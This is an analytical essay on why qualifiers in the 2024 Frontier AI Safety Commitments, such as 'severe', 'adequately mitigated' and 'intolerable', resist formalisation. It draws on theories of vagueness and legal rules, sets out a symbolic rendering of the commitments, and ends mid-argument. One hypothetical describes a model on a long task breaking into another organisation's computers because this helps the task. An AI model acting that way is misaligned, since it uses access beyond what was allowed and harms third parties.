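# Vague qualifiers in AI safety commitments: why "adequately mitigated", "intolerable" and "sufficient" resist formalisation

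## What the commitments say and which words carry them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises that the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea secured from sixteen technology companies on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The companies promised to look for severe risks in their most advanced models, to decide beforehand how much risk would be too much, and to hold a model back if they could not bring its risk below that level. These promises depend on qualifiers such as "severe", "adequately" and "sufficient", which have no agreed measure, so a strict reader and a lenient one will interpret the same sentence differently.

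The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen first signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Cohere and Inflection AI from North America; Mistral AI from France; Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea; Zhipu.ai from China; and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined by 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

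Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that researches how to evaluate advanced models, counts twelve of the twenty companies as having published one by December 2025. Of the other eight, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six as having no framework, IBM as having summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung as having published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having failed to honour the commitment. That is probably right, but it is an interpretation, because whether Samsung's document counts depends on whether the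 risks it deals with are "severe". Publishing a document by a date is the easiest of these promises to check, and even that requires interpreting a vague word.

### The promises in paragraphs II to VI

The full text, which the policy database AGORA holds as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. Paragraph I concerns risk assessment in general, and VII and VIII concern openness to outsiders. In the paragraphs between, the companies promise the following:

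- II. To set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to assess whether a model has crossed them. Trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", should have a say in the thresholds, and the company should explain its choice and give specific examples of intolerable situations.
- III. To explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds.
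- IV. To set out explicit processes for a model that meets or exceeds a threshold, and to continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". In the extreme, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all.
- V. To keep investing in its ability to do all this, which includes monitoring "the adequacy of mitigations".
- VI. To adhere to the preceding paragraphs, including by assigning "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so".

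Some of this vocabulary comes from ordinary risk management. Safety engineers separate inherent risk, the level before anyone applies safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains afterwards. Risk tolerance is the most risk that an organisation or a society will accept, ideally stated as a severity and a probability, for example a given number of deaths no more than once in a given number of years. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are described levels of model ability that trigger further safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk because the danger also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people are trying to make such a weapon.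 Ziosi and colleagues add that many companies now reason about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines. One company compares its model with human performance, another with a competitor's product.

Together, the promises form a series of conditional steps, and almost every step depends on a qualifier. If a company's tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the company adds safeguards, estimates the residual risk, compares that risk with what it is prepared to tolerate, and then either releases the model or holds it back. The companies' own frameworks follow the same pattern. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a key part of them consists of "if-then commitments", which tie a set response to a capability threshold.

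Under the commitments, a risk that is not "severe" needs no threshold and no place in the framework. The commitments do not list which risks are severe, and the governments at Seoul did not supply a list either, leaving the meaning of the word to later work. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed, in a separate statement, to develop shared thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without appropriate mitigations.

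"Adequately mitigated" is the standard for whether a safeguard is enough, which presumably means enough to stop the risk from being intolerable. The UK government's press release paraphrased it as "sufficiently mitigated", and nobody seems to have objected, which suggests that neither adverb had a precise meaning.

Whether a risk is "intolerable" determines whether the company may release a model or continue building it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to humanitarian law and arms control, where the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines rest on the claim that some risks should be prohibited rather than managed. The Seoul sentence borrows the vocabulary of those bans but makes an exception for risks that are adequately mitigated. Mitigation is adequate if the risk is no longer intolerable, so each term is defined by the other.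 Their meaning therefore has to come from the thresholds, which each company writes for itself.

To make these judgements, a company needs "sufficient resources": the staff, computing power and time to test a model properly before the launch date. A company that gives its safety team too little of these can still appear to keep every other commitment, because a team that looks less hard will find fewer breaches.

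The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the commitments, and each time it determines whether a duty applies at all. The four duties are to assess risk before and during training, to take account of evaluations, to seek a home government's input on thresholds, and to share with governments what the company will not publish. A company that never found it appropriate to consult its government about thresholds would struggle to justify that, but it could cite the wording in its defence.

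### Who does the assessing

Under paragraph IV, a company may proceed only if "they assess" that the residual risk is low enough, where "they" means the companies. Paragraph II is less clear, because "would be deemed intolerable" does not specify who decides. Lawyers at Freshfields, summarising the commitments for clients, wrote that each company would outline the thresholds at which risks would be deemed "by it" to be intolerable. This reading fits the rest of the text, though the commitments do not include the words "by it".

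A note at the end of the commitments, however, reads, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." It does not specify who should be able to assess this. If only the company can, the note adds little to paragraph IV. If outsiders should be able to as well, they need the evidence and a threshold whose meaning does not depend on the company's opinion. Paragraph VII lets a company withhold evidence where publication would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", which the company must also judge. It should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, as appropriate.

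These two provisions are compatible only if the thresholds set a substantive standard. If a company's threshold amounts to "the point at which we would regard the risk as unacceptable", an outsider could show a breach only by catching the company contradicting itself. If the threshold instead describes a task and a way of testing for it, the company still does the assessing, but someone else could repeat the test and get a different answer. Nearly all the benefits people hope to gain from more definite wording depend on moving thresholds from the first kind towards the second.

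### Five ways for a word to be indefinite

Critics tend to call all of this "vague", and they are often right, but the word covers several defects that need different repairs. (One of them is no defect.)

A word is vague in the strict sense when there is no sharp boundary between the cases where it applies and the cases where it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* defines a term as vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, where informed and competent speakers can neither clearly apply the word nor clearly withhold it. For example, a model that helps an attacker kill thousands of people poses a "severe" risk, and a model that helps a teenager deface a school website does not. A model that helps criminals shut down a regional hospital network for two days is a borderline case, because someone could know everything about the outage and still not know whether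 to call it severe.

A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings, and a drafter can fix this by choosing one. "Threshold", for example, seems to change its meaning between paragraphs. In paragraph II it most naturally means the level of capability at which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards. In paragraph IV residual risk must stay below it, so it has to be a level of risk with the safeguards in place. A filter that blocks dangerous answers lowers the residual risk but leaves the model's underlying ability unchanged, so the same model can be over the threshold in one sense and under it in the other. The closing note permits companies to define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting of use. One added sentence saying which meaning was intended could remove this ambiguity, but a sentence of that kind could not fix "severe", because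 "severe" is vague and intention alone cannot give it a boundary that it lacks.

A general term covers many cases, but it can still be perfectly precise. The commitments define "home government" as the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. This covers the governments of the United States, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, and leaves hardly any doubtful cases. People who complain that a commitment is vague sometimes mean only that it is general, in which case more detail would satisfy them.

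Open texture is the possibility that a word with settled uses will meet an unforeseen case that its past use does not decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses an English prosecution from 1951, when it was an offence to use a "vehicle" on the road without pneumatic tyres. A man named Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on his chicken coop and towed it behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court reversed the decision. Competent English speakers therefore disagreed about whether the coop was a vehicle. The main example in the commitments is "deploy", whose settled use is release to customers. A company that keeps a model unreleased but uses it for its own internal research may or may not have deployed it.

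Evaluative language calls for a judgement of what is good, bad or good enough. "Intolerable" is the clearest example in the text. Two people could agree on the exact probability that a model will contribute to a disaster, and on the number of deaths, and still disagree about whether the risk should be tolerated. Better measurement would not settle their disagreement. "Adequately" is vague as well as evaluative, which may be why it is so hard to formalise.

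### Three things "formalise" can mean

Someone who asks for the commitments to be formalised may be asking for a logical form. This means rewriting a sentence so that its structure is explicit and the inferences it licenses are plain. The core of paragraph IV comes out roughly as

∀m (R(m) ≥ T → ¬D(m))

or, in words: for every model m, if the residual risk R(m) meets or exceeds the threshold T, then the company does not develop or deploy m. This is useful as far as it goes. It shows, for instance, that the rule is silent about what a company should do when it cannot estimate R(m). But the notation supplies no way of finding R(m) and no value for T. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, remarks that to find precise terms one has to look to the languages of logic and mathematics, and it would be a mistake to infer that a vague term becomes precise when someone writes it as a letter.

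A different request is for a measurable definition. The encyclopedia's law entry gives the example of a statute that fixes the tread depth at which a tyre counts as bald, so that virtually every tyre is clearly bald or not bald for legal purposes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly calls for risk tiers that "are measurable". Such a definition stipulates a meaning rather than reporting the one the word already had. Someone who defines "child" as anyone under eighteen is departing from ordinary usage for a purpose, and others may judge the definition by how simple and useful it is and how well it fits the clear cases. The measure may also miss part of what mattered. A boy with a body mass index above 30 counts as obese, but the formula doesn't account for the ratio of fat to muscle, so a parent who has calculated it may still wonder whether he is really obese.

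The most demanding request is for a procedure that leads anyone who follows it to the same answer, given the same facts, about whether the company has kept its word. Value added tax in Britain works like this because the official and the shopkeeper both multiply by the same 20 per cent rate. For an AI commitment, the procedure would have to specify the tests, who runs them, how much effort they put into drawing out a model's abilities, the score that counts as a breach, and the default when results conflict. A measurable definition is only one part of this. Naming a decision-maker is not enough either, because two boards voting on whether safeguards are adequate might reach different verdicts on the same facts.

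When people in AI policy complain that the commitments are not formal enough, they usually want this procedure for returning a verdict, or as much of it as they can get, so "formalisation" on its own is best kept for that meaning. One of their practical reasons is that staff, customers and rival companies would like to know in advance what a company will do when a test comes back badly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's promises to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level as "vague and discretionary", and asks the company to state the maximum risk it would accept in each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity. The paper notes that the company will operate with some risk tolerance whether or not it writes one down.

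Precise terms would also make it easier to compare companies. In the press release of 21 May 2024, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge "whether individual companies are doing enough for safety", and Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, wanted thresholds to be "interoperable" across companies and countries. A shared measure would be enough for both aims, even without a full procedure for deciding what counts as "intolerable", but twenty companies that each define the word for themselves do not have a shared measure.

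Enforcement complicates the case for formalisation. Traffic law uses both rules, which fix their content in advance, and standards, which leave it to whoever applies them. A speed limit is a rule, while the ban on careless driving is a vague standard, because bad driving takes too many forms for any single measurement to catch. Courts can still enforce the ban because a judge has the authority and the duty to decide doubtful cases. The Seoul commitments also contain standards, but no one has been appointed to decide what "adequately" requires in a disputed case. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that when a member of parliament asked in July 2025 how the British government was making sure that signatories honoured their promises, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected them "to stand by their agreements" and that its AI Security Institute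 was in discussions with the major developers. The wording of the commitments therefore has to give more guidance than it would in traffic law, where a court would help settle its meaning.

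## Arguments from philosophy and law for why these words have no sharp boundary

Philosophers of language and law have found reasons to expect that defining "adequately mitigated" in advance will only partly settle its meaning if no court will do so. There are four difficulties, and solving one leaves the other three. Adequacy comes in degrees with no natural stopping point, and it combines several considerations into one verdict. The term will also have to be applied to cases its drafters did not imagine, and it depends on a judgement about what people should have to put up with.

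### Small steps in a failure rate

Suppose a company protects a model with a filter that should block requests for help with biological weapons, and testers measure how often such requests get through. Suppose too that everyone accepts a failure rate of 0.1% as adequate. (Some people wouldn't, but the example needs a starting point.) A further tenth of a percentage point hardly seems enough to turn an adequate safeguard into an inadequate one. That gives the following argument:

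- A filter that fails 0.1% of the time is adequate.
- If a filter that fails 0.1% of the time is adequate, so is one that fails 0.2% of the time.
- If a filter that fails 0.2% of the time is adequate, so is one that fails 0.3% of the time.
- And so on, up to: if a filter that fails 99.9% of the time is adequate, so is one that fails 100% of the time.
- Therefore a filter that blocks nothing is adequate.

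Each of the argument's 999 steps seems acceptable. The argument also works in reverse. If a filter that fails every time is inadequate, and lowering the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points never makes an inadequate filter adequate, then after 1,000 such steps a filter that never fails is inadequate too.

Philosophers call this a sorites paradox, from the Greek for "heap", because the ancient version adds grains of wheat one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) states that the puzzle needs a series of cases ordered along a dimension that determines whether the word applies. Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last.

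The puzzle holds as long as the steps are small enough. One could object that steps of 0.1 percentage points are too large, since going from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the number of dangerous answers, and every step lets through another thousand out of a million dangerous requests. With steps of 0.0001 percentage points, each step lets through only one more request in a million, and it is hard to believe that a single request makes the difference between adequate and inadequate.

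The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington on an everyday example of the same reasoning, the dieter who doesn't care about the difference one chocolate will make. A product team with a launch date is in much the same position, because delaying by a month to remove a tenth of a point may never seem worth it, however many tenths have already accumulated.

Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Epistemicists, notably Timothy Williamson, think that one of the "if" premises is false. In their view, there is an exact failure rate at which adequacy ends, but we cannot find out what it is. Williamson holds that how speakers are disposed to use a word fixes its boundary, but nobody can survey all those dispositions or knows how they combine to fix it. He also thinks that knowledge here requires a margin for error, so a reviewer can know that a 2.0% failure rate is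 adequate only if 2.1% is also adequate.

If Williamson is right, a drafter who writes "2%" has almost certainly missed the true boundary and replaced it with another. A company that wants to know it has kept its word, rather than be right by luck, has to stay well inside the boundary. That advice is sound on any theory of vagueness, but Williamson's theory is harder to accept because it requires unknowable boundaries that depend, in an unknowable way, on patterns of use that nobody can fully know. People have been talking about adequately mitigated AI risks for only a few years, and it would be surprising if so little use had already fixed the boundary at 2.3% rather than 2.4%.

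Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine, say that the meaning of a vague word leaves its boundary undecided. There are many acceptable ways to make the word precise, and a statement is true only if it is true on all of them. If every acceptable way of making "adequate" precise puts the cut-off somewhere between a 1% and a 10% failure rate, then a filter that fails 0.5% of the time is adequate and one that fails 20% of the time is inadequate. For a filter that fails 4% of the time, neither verdict is true. Yet it is true that the 4% filter is either adequate or inadequate, because each way of making the word precise puts it on one side or the other. Critics find it implausible that, on this view, it is also true that there is a cut-off, even though no particular number can truly be called the cut-off.

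This view gives a drafter some freedom. Any cut-off between 1% and 10% is consistent with the word's meaning, so the drafter has to choose one and justify it on other grounds. But the range is vague too, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness. If 10% is an acceptable cut-off, 10.1% presumably is as well, so the paradox also applies to the limits of the range.

Degree theorists say that truth itself comes in degrees. Let "this filter is adequate" be wholly true (degree 1) up to a failure rate of 1%, wholly false (degree 0) from 11% upwards, and let it fall in a straight line between them. Each tenth of a point then costs 0.01 of a degree. In the standard system, which comes from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional whose "if" part has degree a and whose "then" part has degree b has the degree

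min(1, 1 − a + b)

so every conditional on the slope has degree 0.99. The premises look true because they very nearly are, and a hundred tiny losses add up to a falsehood.

This theory suits graded responses, such as giving a model to fewer customers as the degree of adequacy falls. But paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments requires a yes-or-no decision, so somebody still has to decide which degree is enough to proceed. The theory also doesn't justify the numbers. I could have drawn the slope from 2% to 7% without contradicting the meaning of "adequate".

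None of the three theories supplies a figure, but a drafter can choose one under any of them. If only the failure rate mattered, a company could write "no more than 1%" and have a workable rule, even though 0.99% and 1.01% hardly differ. The fact that mitigation comes in degrees is therefore a weak reason, on its own, for thinking that "adequately mitigated" resists formalisation.

### Several dimensions and no exchange rate

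Whether a safeguard is adequate depends not only on its failure rate but also on how likely harm is, how bad it would be, whether anyone could undo it, how much we can trust the tests, and perhaps what a better safeguard would cost. The sorites argument worked only because it varied the failure rate and held these other factors fixed.

Suppose a company can either keep a model on its own computers behind a filter that fails 2% of the time, or train the model to refuse, with a failure rate of 0.5%, and publish it for download. The published version fails less often, but the company can't take it back. An assessor who regards an irreversible failure as twice as bad as a reversible one will prefer publication, since 0.5 times two is less than 2, while one who regards it as ten times as bad will prefer the filter. The verdict changes at a factor of four, and the meaning of "adequately mitigated"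 doesn't determine whether the right factor is above or below that.

Confidence in a measured failure rate raises a similar problem. One failure in 200 trials and 100 failures in 20,000 both give a rate of 0.5%, but the small test is compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.7%, and the large one with a rate little more than 0.6%. A company might reasonably prefer a 1% rate measured over many trials to a 0.5% rate measured over few, but it is unclear how much extra testing would justify accepting a rate half a percentage point higher.

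The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem for degree theories of vagueness. Red patches differ in hue, brightness and saturation, so there may be no answer to which of two reddish patches is redder. If some safeguards likewise can't be ranked by adequacy, there is no single scale on which to mark a threshold. A formula that weights each dimension would create such a scale, but whoever chose the weights would have decided the hard cases in advance.

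A limit on one dimension avoids the need to weigh several dimensions against each other, but it misclassifies some cases. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a legal definition over-inclusive when it covers cases that need no regulation, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do. A 1% limit on a filter's failure rate would probably be both. It would stop a heavily monitored trial with a few vetted scientists because the filter failed 1.2% of the time, and it would allow the irreversible release of a model whose filter failed 0.9% of the time.

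### Cases that nobody foresaw

Even if the company agrees on its weights and writes them into a precise formula, it can still meet a case that the formula doesn't decide. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann explained why in *Verifiability* (1968, first published in 1945), which attacks the theory that a statement is meaningful only if observation could conclusively verify it. Margalit's *Open Texture* summarises the argument: no set of rules can determine how to apply an empirical term in every possible situation, because we cannot envisage every situation.

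Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote Waismann's discussion of the sentence "There is a cat next door". If you went to look, stroked the animal and heard it purr, but it then grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying, our use of "cat" so far would not settle whether the sentence was true. Waismann makes the same point about gold, which chemists of his day could identify by the lines in its spectrum. A substance might pass every test for gold and also give off a new kind of radiation. "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot," he wrote.

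A less fanciful example, which Shapiro and Roberts take from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, is the word "mother". People could once safely assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. After medicine separated these roles, asking which woman was the real mother became fruitless. Shapiro and Roberts suggest that open texture often becomes apparent when an assumption behind a word's normal use fails in this way. Speakers can then decide the new cases one way or the other, let the word acquire several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

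"No more than 1% of dangerous requests get through" rests on assumptions of that kind, including that the danger comes from answering someone's request. If a company sets a model to work on a long task, and the model breaks into another organisation's computers because this happens to help with the task, the failure rate doesn't change, because nobody made a dangerous request. The 1% figure is still exact, but it doesn't measure whether the company had adequately mitigated the risk. The company could add a clause about unrequested actions, but that clause would rest on assumptions of its own.

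Shapiro and Roberts note that people get a term "precise enough for whatever purposes are at hand", and that deciding every possible case in advance is hard and not particularly helpful. The word "mother", for example, worked for centuries, but drafters in a field where the product changes several times a year will meet unforeseen cases sooner. Ben-Yami (2025) argues that Waismann conflates what words mean with what we can know, and seems to think that only definitions can draw boundaries. Ben-Yami prefers Wittgenstein's version of the idea. If boundaries can come from something other than definitions, a gap in the wording need not leave people without guidance.

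The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the term "open texture" into legal theory. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) explains his view through his example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The word "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, which includes cars, and a surrounding "penumbra" of disputed cases, such as bicycles and roller skates. A judge simply applies the word to cases in the core, but has discretion in the penumbra and must consider such things as the rule's purpose. If the council was worried about high speeds, for example, the judge might exclude bicycles but allow tricycles. Each decision becomes a precedent for later disputes, and over the years these precedents settle cases that the original wording left open.

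"Adequately mitigated" also has a core. A safeguard that independent experts have attacked for months without success falls within it, and an instruction that an untrained user can talk the model out of following falls outside. The penumbra might include a filter that stops novices but only delays a trained biologist. Hart's account gives some reason for optimism about such cases, because courts apply words like "reasonable" without defining them. But it also shows that courts need a stream of disputes and published decisions that bind later judges to do this, and the Seoul commitments came with neither.

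### What may be imposed on whom

People who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about what is "intolerable", even when no case is borderline or unforeseen. Suppose two assessors agree that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. They also agree that the expected loss is one death per hundred years and that the model will help doctors save more lives than that. One concludes that the risk is tolerable. The other disagrees because the people who might die were never asked, many of them will never use the model, and the company's shareholders collect the profit.

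*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) describes such disagreements using two terms from the organisational theorist Karl Weick. Uncertainty is a lack of information, so more data reduces it. Equivocality means that the same information has several conflicting interpretations, and more data does not reduce it. A dispute involves equivocality if it would continue even when everybody knew all the facts, and uncertainty if it would not.

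Some disputes of this kind may be permanent. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea of an "essentially contested" concept, one whose correct application people dispute permanently and legitimately. Li's examples are justice, democracy, fairness and art. I doubt that "intolerable risk" belongs on the list in its own right, since it has no tradition of thought comparable to those about justice. But people who call a risk intolerable are usually relying on some view of what is fair to those exposed, so the dispute about fairness seems to extend to the word "intolerable".

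Li goes further and argues that formalising some practical knowledge destroys it. This is probably too strong for safety work, where a written limit loses some of what an experienced engineer knows but keeps a good deal of it. The argument from value also applies less widely than it first appears to. Many disputes over whether an AI risk is tolerable are really about how likely the disaster is, and better evidence would shrink them. Even when the dispute is about values, a decision is possible, since a parliament can set a maximum risk by majority vote while its members still disagree about fairness. The vote gives the limit an authority that no measurement could, so the hard question for "intolerable" is who has the standing to decide.

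### Why drafters choose such words anyway

Drafters also often have good reasons to choose vague wording. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the economic costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use, because everyone who obeys or applies them must work out the content afresh.

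The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends partly on how often it will be used. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts need 600 days to agree on an exact test for adequate mitigation and ten days to apply it each time. Writing "adequately mitigated" takes only 20 days, but each decision under it takes 50, because the assessors have to argue from first principles. The rule takes 580 more days to write and saves 40 days per decision, so it saves time overall from the fifteenth decision onwards. If new techniques make the test obsolete every year, it has to be used at least fifteen times a year to save time. One company with three or four major releases a year would then do better with the standard, while twenty such companies sharing a test would do better with the rule.

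In Kaplow's comparison, people are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires, whereas a standard may get its content only after they have acted. This delay matters a great deal when the harm is irreversible. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, also separates when a law gets its content from how detailed that content is. A standard can become very detailed if somebody adjudicates it, but without an adjudicator, the work that the drafters saved at the start may never get done. A standard also gives a company leeway, because the company knows better than anyone else what a stronger safeguard would cost it and can argue that the cost would be unreasonable.

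In *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott (1997) argued that nobody can eliminate vagueness from law and, more tentatively, that the resulting indeterminacies are not trivial. He later argued that vague law can be better than precise law. Precise laws can produce the arbitrary decisions that critics blame on vague ones, for example when an exact limit separates two safeguards that nobody could tell apart in practice. For some purposes, a precise rule may be impossible to write. A vague standard can also leave a decision to someone well placed to make it, or encourage people to work out sensible arrangements among themselves. These arguments apply to AI safeguards, where the companies know their own systems and the best methods keep changing.

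Roy Sorensen, an epistemicist like Williamson, objects to the argument from delegation. He argues that handing a question to officials makes sense if they are better placed to find the answer, but that nobody can find it in a true borderline case. He suspects that many of the benefits credited to vagueness really come from generality. "Use suitable safeguards" is helpful because it covers many kinds of safeguard, and it would be just as helpful if "suitable" had a sharp boundary. The reply is that delegation can be useful even when officials are no better placed to find the answer, because a dispute may simply need to be settled. The chapter *Vagueness and the Law* uses the usefulness of legal vagueness to test epistemicism against the view that vague words are only partly defined. Partial definition seems to me to fit delegation better, because an official can fill a gap in a definition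 but cannot find an unknowable line.

Vague words also let people who disagree sign the same document. Cass Sunstein, whose work Caputo discusses alongside Hart's, observed that judges and citizens can often agree on the result of a case while disagreeing about the principles behind it. He called these "incompletely theorized agreements" and thought they help people with incompatible values live under one law. Two safety officers might both reject a release, one because she expects too many deaths and the other because the public never consented, without settling which reason is better.

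The Seoul text seems to be incomplete in the opposite way, because its signatories agreed on the words but left open which models the words would rule out. That agreement still has some value as a starting point, but it lacks the main advantage Sunstein claimed, that decisions about concrete cases give later decision-makers fixed points to reason from. Caputo criticises attempts to let the public choose principles for AI systems on related grounds, since he expects them to produce vague agreement on concepts that sound good. This doesn't prove that the drafters at Seoul had Kaplow's or Endicott's reasons in mind, because haste or a wish not to be tied down would have produced the same adjectives.

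### Who gains power from a vague duty

Despite all these advantages, vague duties face an old objection from the rule of law. A vague duty gives power to whoever applies it, and people subject to that power can't know what it requires of them. Schuett describes how two legal systems guard against this. European Union law has a principle of legal certainty, under which people must be able to know exactly what obligations the rules impose on them. The United States has a vagueness doctrine, which the Supreme Court expressed in 1926 by condemning statutes so unclear that people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess" at their meaning. Schuett also lists flexibility among the qualities of a good legal definition, and he found that existing definitions of AI were both flexible and highly vague, two qualities that often occur together.

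Both doctrines protect the person under a duty from the official who enforces it. Under the Seoul commitments, the company fills both roles. It promises adequate mitigation and then decides what is adequate, so it has no need of fair notice, and the vagueness works in its favour. The public and the company's customers and competitors are left guessing. The usual legal remedy, striking the vague duty down or reading it narrowly, would make things worse here because it would relieve the company of its promise and leave the public with less than before.

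Courts hold the same kind of discretion, which is acceptable because it is constrained. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) lists several of the constraints. A judge must be impartial and give reasons that others can examine, and an appeal court can correct the result. A judge also may not decline to decide because the law is unclear. A company assessing its own model has money at stake in the answer. It can keep part of its reasoning confidential, no one hears appeals, and it can put off answering an awkward question while it continues to use the model internally. Public criticism and the conscience of its own staff do restrain it, but only if people find out what it decided.

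A defender of the present arrangement can fairly reply that a judge would know far less about the model than the company's engineers, who will usually be the first to understand what has gone wrong. This is a serious argument for questions of degree and for most unforeseen cases. It is much weaker for deciding how to trade a cheaper safeguard against a less reversible harm, and it hardly applies to deciding what risks strangers should have to tolerate, because being able to measure a failure rate precisely gives an engineer no more right than anyone else to make that decision.

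## What happens when the commitments are translated into logic

Translating the Seoul commitments into logic shows which parts of the text depend on someone deciding how much risk strangers should have to tolerate, but it cannot determine that amount. Words such as "if", "only if", "unless" and "not" have standard symbols, and so do duties, but qualifiers such as "intolerable" become letters that nobody has defined.

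### Paragraphs II and IV in symbols

Let m stand for any model a company builds and T for its threshold. The translation also needs these symbols:

- S(m): m poses a severe risk.
- A(m): the company has adequately mitigated that risk.
- I(m): the risk is intolerable.
- X(m): whatever the threshold measures, which paragraph II leaves open.
- R(m): the residual risk of m.
- D(m): the company develops m further or deploys it.
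- J(…): the company judges that the statement in brackets is true.
- O(…): the statement in brackets ought to be true.

The sign ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". Paragraph II requires the company to set a threshold for which the following holds:

∀m ((S(m) ∧ X(m) ≥ T ∧ ¬A(m)) → I(m))

In words, a severe risk posed by any model is intolerable if the model has reached the threshold and the company has not adequately mitigated the risk.

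This is the usual logical reading of "unless". The formula doesn't imply that an adequately mitigated risk is tolerable, although most readers would assume that it is. The drafters presumably meant that too, but expressing it requires a second formula, A(m) → ¬I(m).

The earlier formula for paragraph IV left out the company's own judgement. With that included, the central condition is

∀m (D(m) → J(R(m) < T))

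or, in words, the company continues with a model only if it judges that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. The paragraph then adds a promise for extreme cases. Let M(m) mean that some available mitigation would keep the risk of m below the threshold:

∀m (¬M(m) → O(¬D(m)))

If no mitigation would work, the company ought not to develop or deploy the model. This formula has no J because the duty depends on what mitigations can do, not on what the company believes about them. A company that sincerely overestimates its filter can therefore satisfy the first condition and break the second.

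The duties also require different things. In AGORA's copy of the text, the companies promise to "set out explicit processes" containing the first condition, while in the extreme case they directly "commit not to develop or deploy". Paragraph VI adds a promise to adhere to the earlier paragraphs, but read very literally, a company could adhere to the first duty by setting out a process without following it. Few companies would want to defend that reading in public, and adding "and follow" after "set out" would rule it out.

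The translation leaves S, A and I undefined. A computer could check every inference from these formulas but could not determine whether S(m) is true for any actual model.

### Two meanings of "threshold"

Anyone using the formula for paragraph II first has to decide whether X(m) is the risk before mitigation or the residual risk after it, because "threshold" could apply to either. Suppose the threshold is a one-in-10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to an attack with mass casualties, and a particular model's chance is one in 1,000 without safeguards and one in 50,000 with them. The model has breached the threshold if X(m) is the risk before mitigation, but not if it is the residual risk.

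Paragraph II makes more sense on the first reading. On the second, the threshold applies to residual risk, which already takes safeguards into account, so "unless adequately mitigated" would add nothing. But paragraphs III and V treat a threshold as a ceiling on residual risk. Paragraph IV begins with models whose risks "meet or exceed" the thresholds, as if reaching a threshold were a normal event that triggers a process, and then treats the thresholds as a ceiling.

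The official summaries differ in the same way. The 27-nation statement describes a trigger, which a company can pass without failing, provided that it responds. The UK government's press release on the companies' promises describes a ceiling, because it says they will ensure that thresholds "are not surpassed".

The commitments can be read charitably as setting one level of risk, T, and comparing a model's risk with it before and after mitigation. This reading works if T is a level of risk, but it fails if a company defines its thresholds by capabilities, as the commitments allow. Residual risk can't be below a threshold such as "can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon", because that threshold describes a capability and not an amount of risk.

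The repair is to use two symbols. Let K(m) be the model's capability, C the capability that triggers the process, and T the ceiling on residual risk:

∀m (K(m) ≥ C → (D(m) → J(R(m) < T)))

A model that reaches the trigger may go forward only if the company judges its residual risk to be below the ceiling. This rule removes the ambiguity but does not determine where C or T should be set.

### Definitions that go round in a circle

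Suppose the drafters make this repair. Paragraph V connects "the adequacy of mitigations" with keeping risks below the thresholds, so the natural definition of "adequately mitigated" is

A(m) ↔ R(m) < T

where ↔ means "exactly when". The ceiling, in turn, is supposed to be the point at which a risk becomes intolerable:

I(m) ↔ R(m) ≥ T

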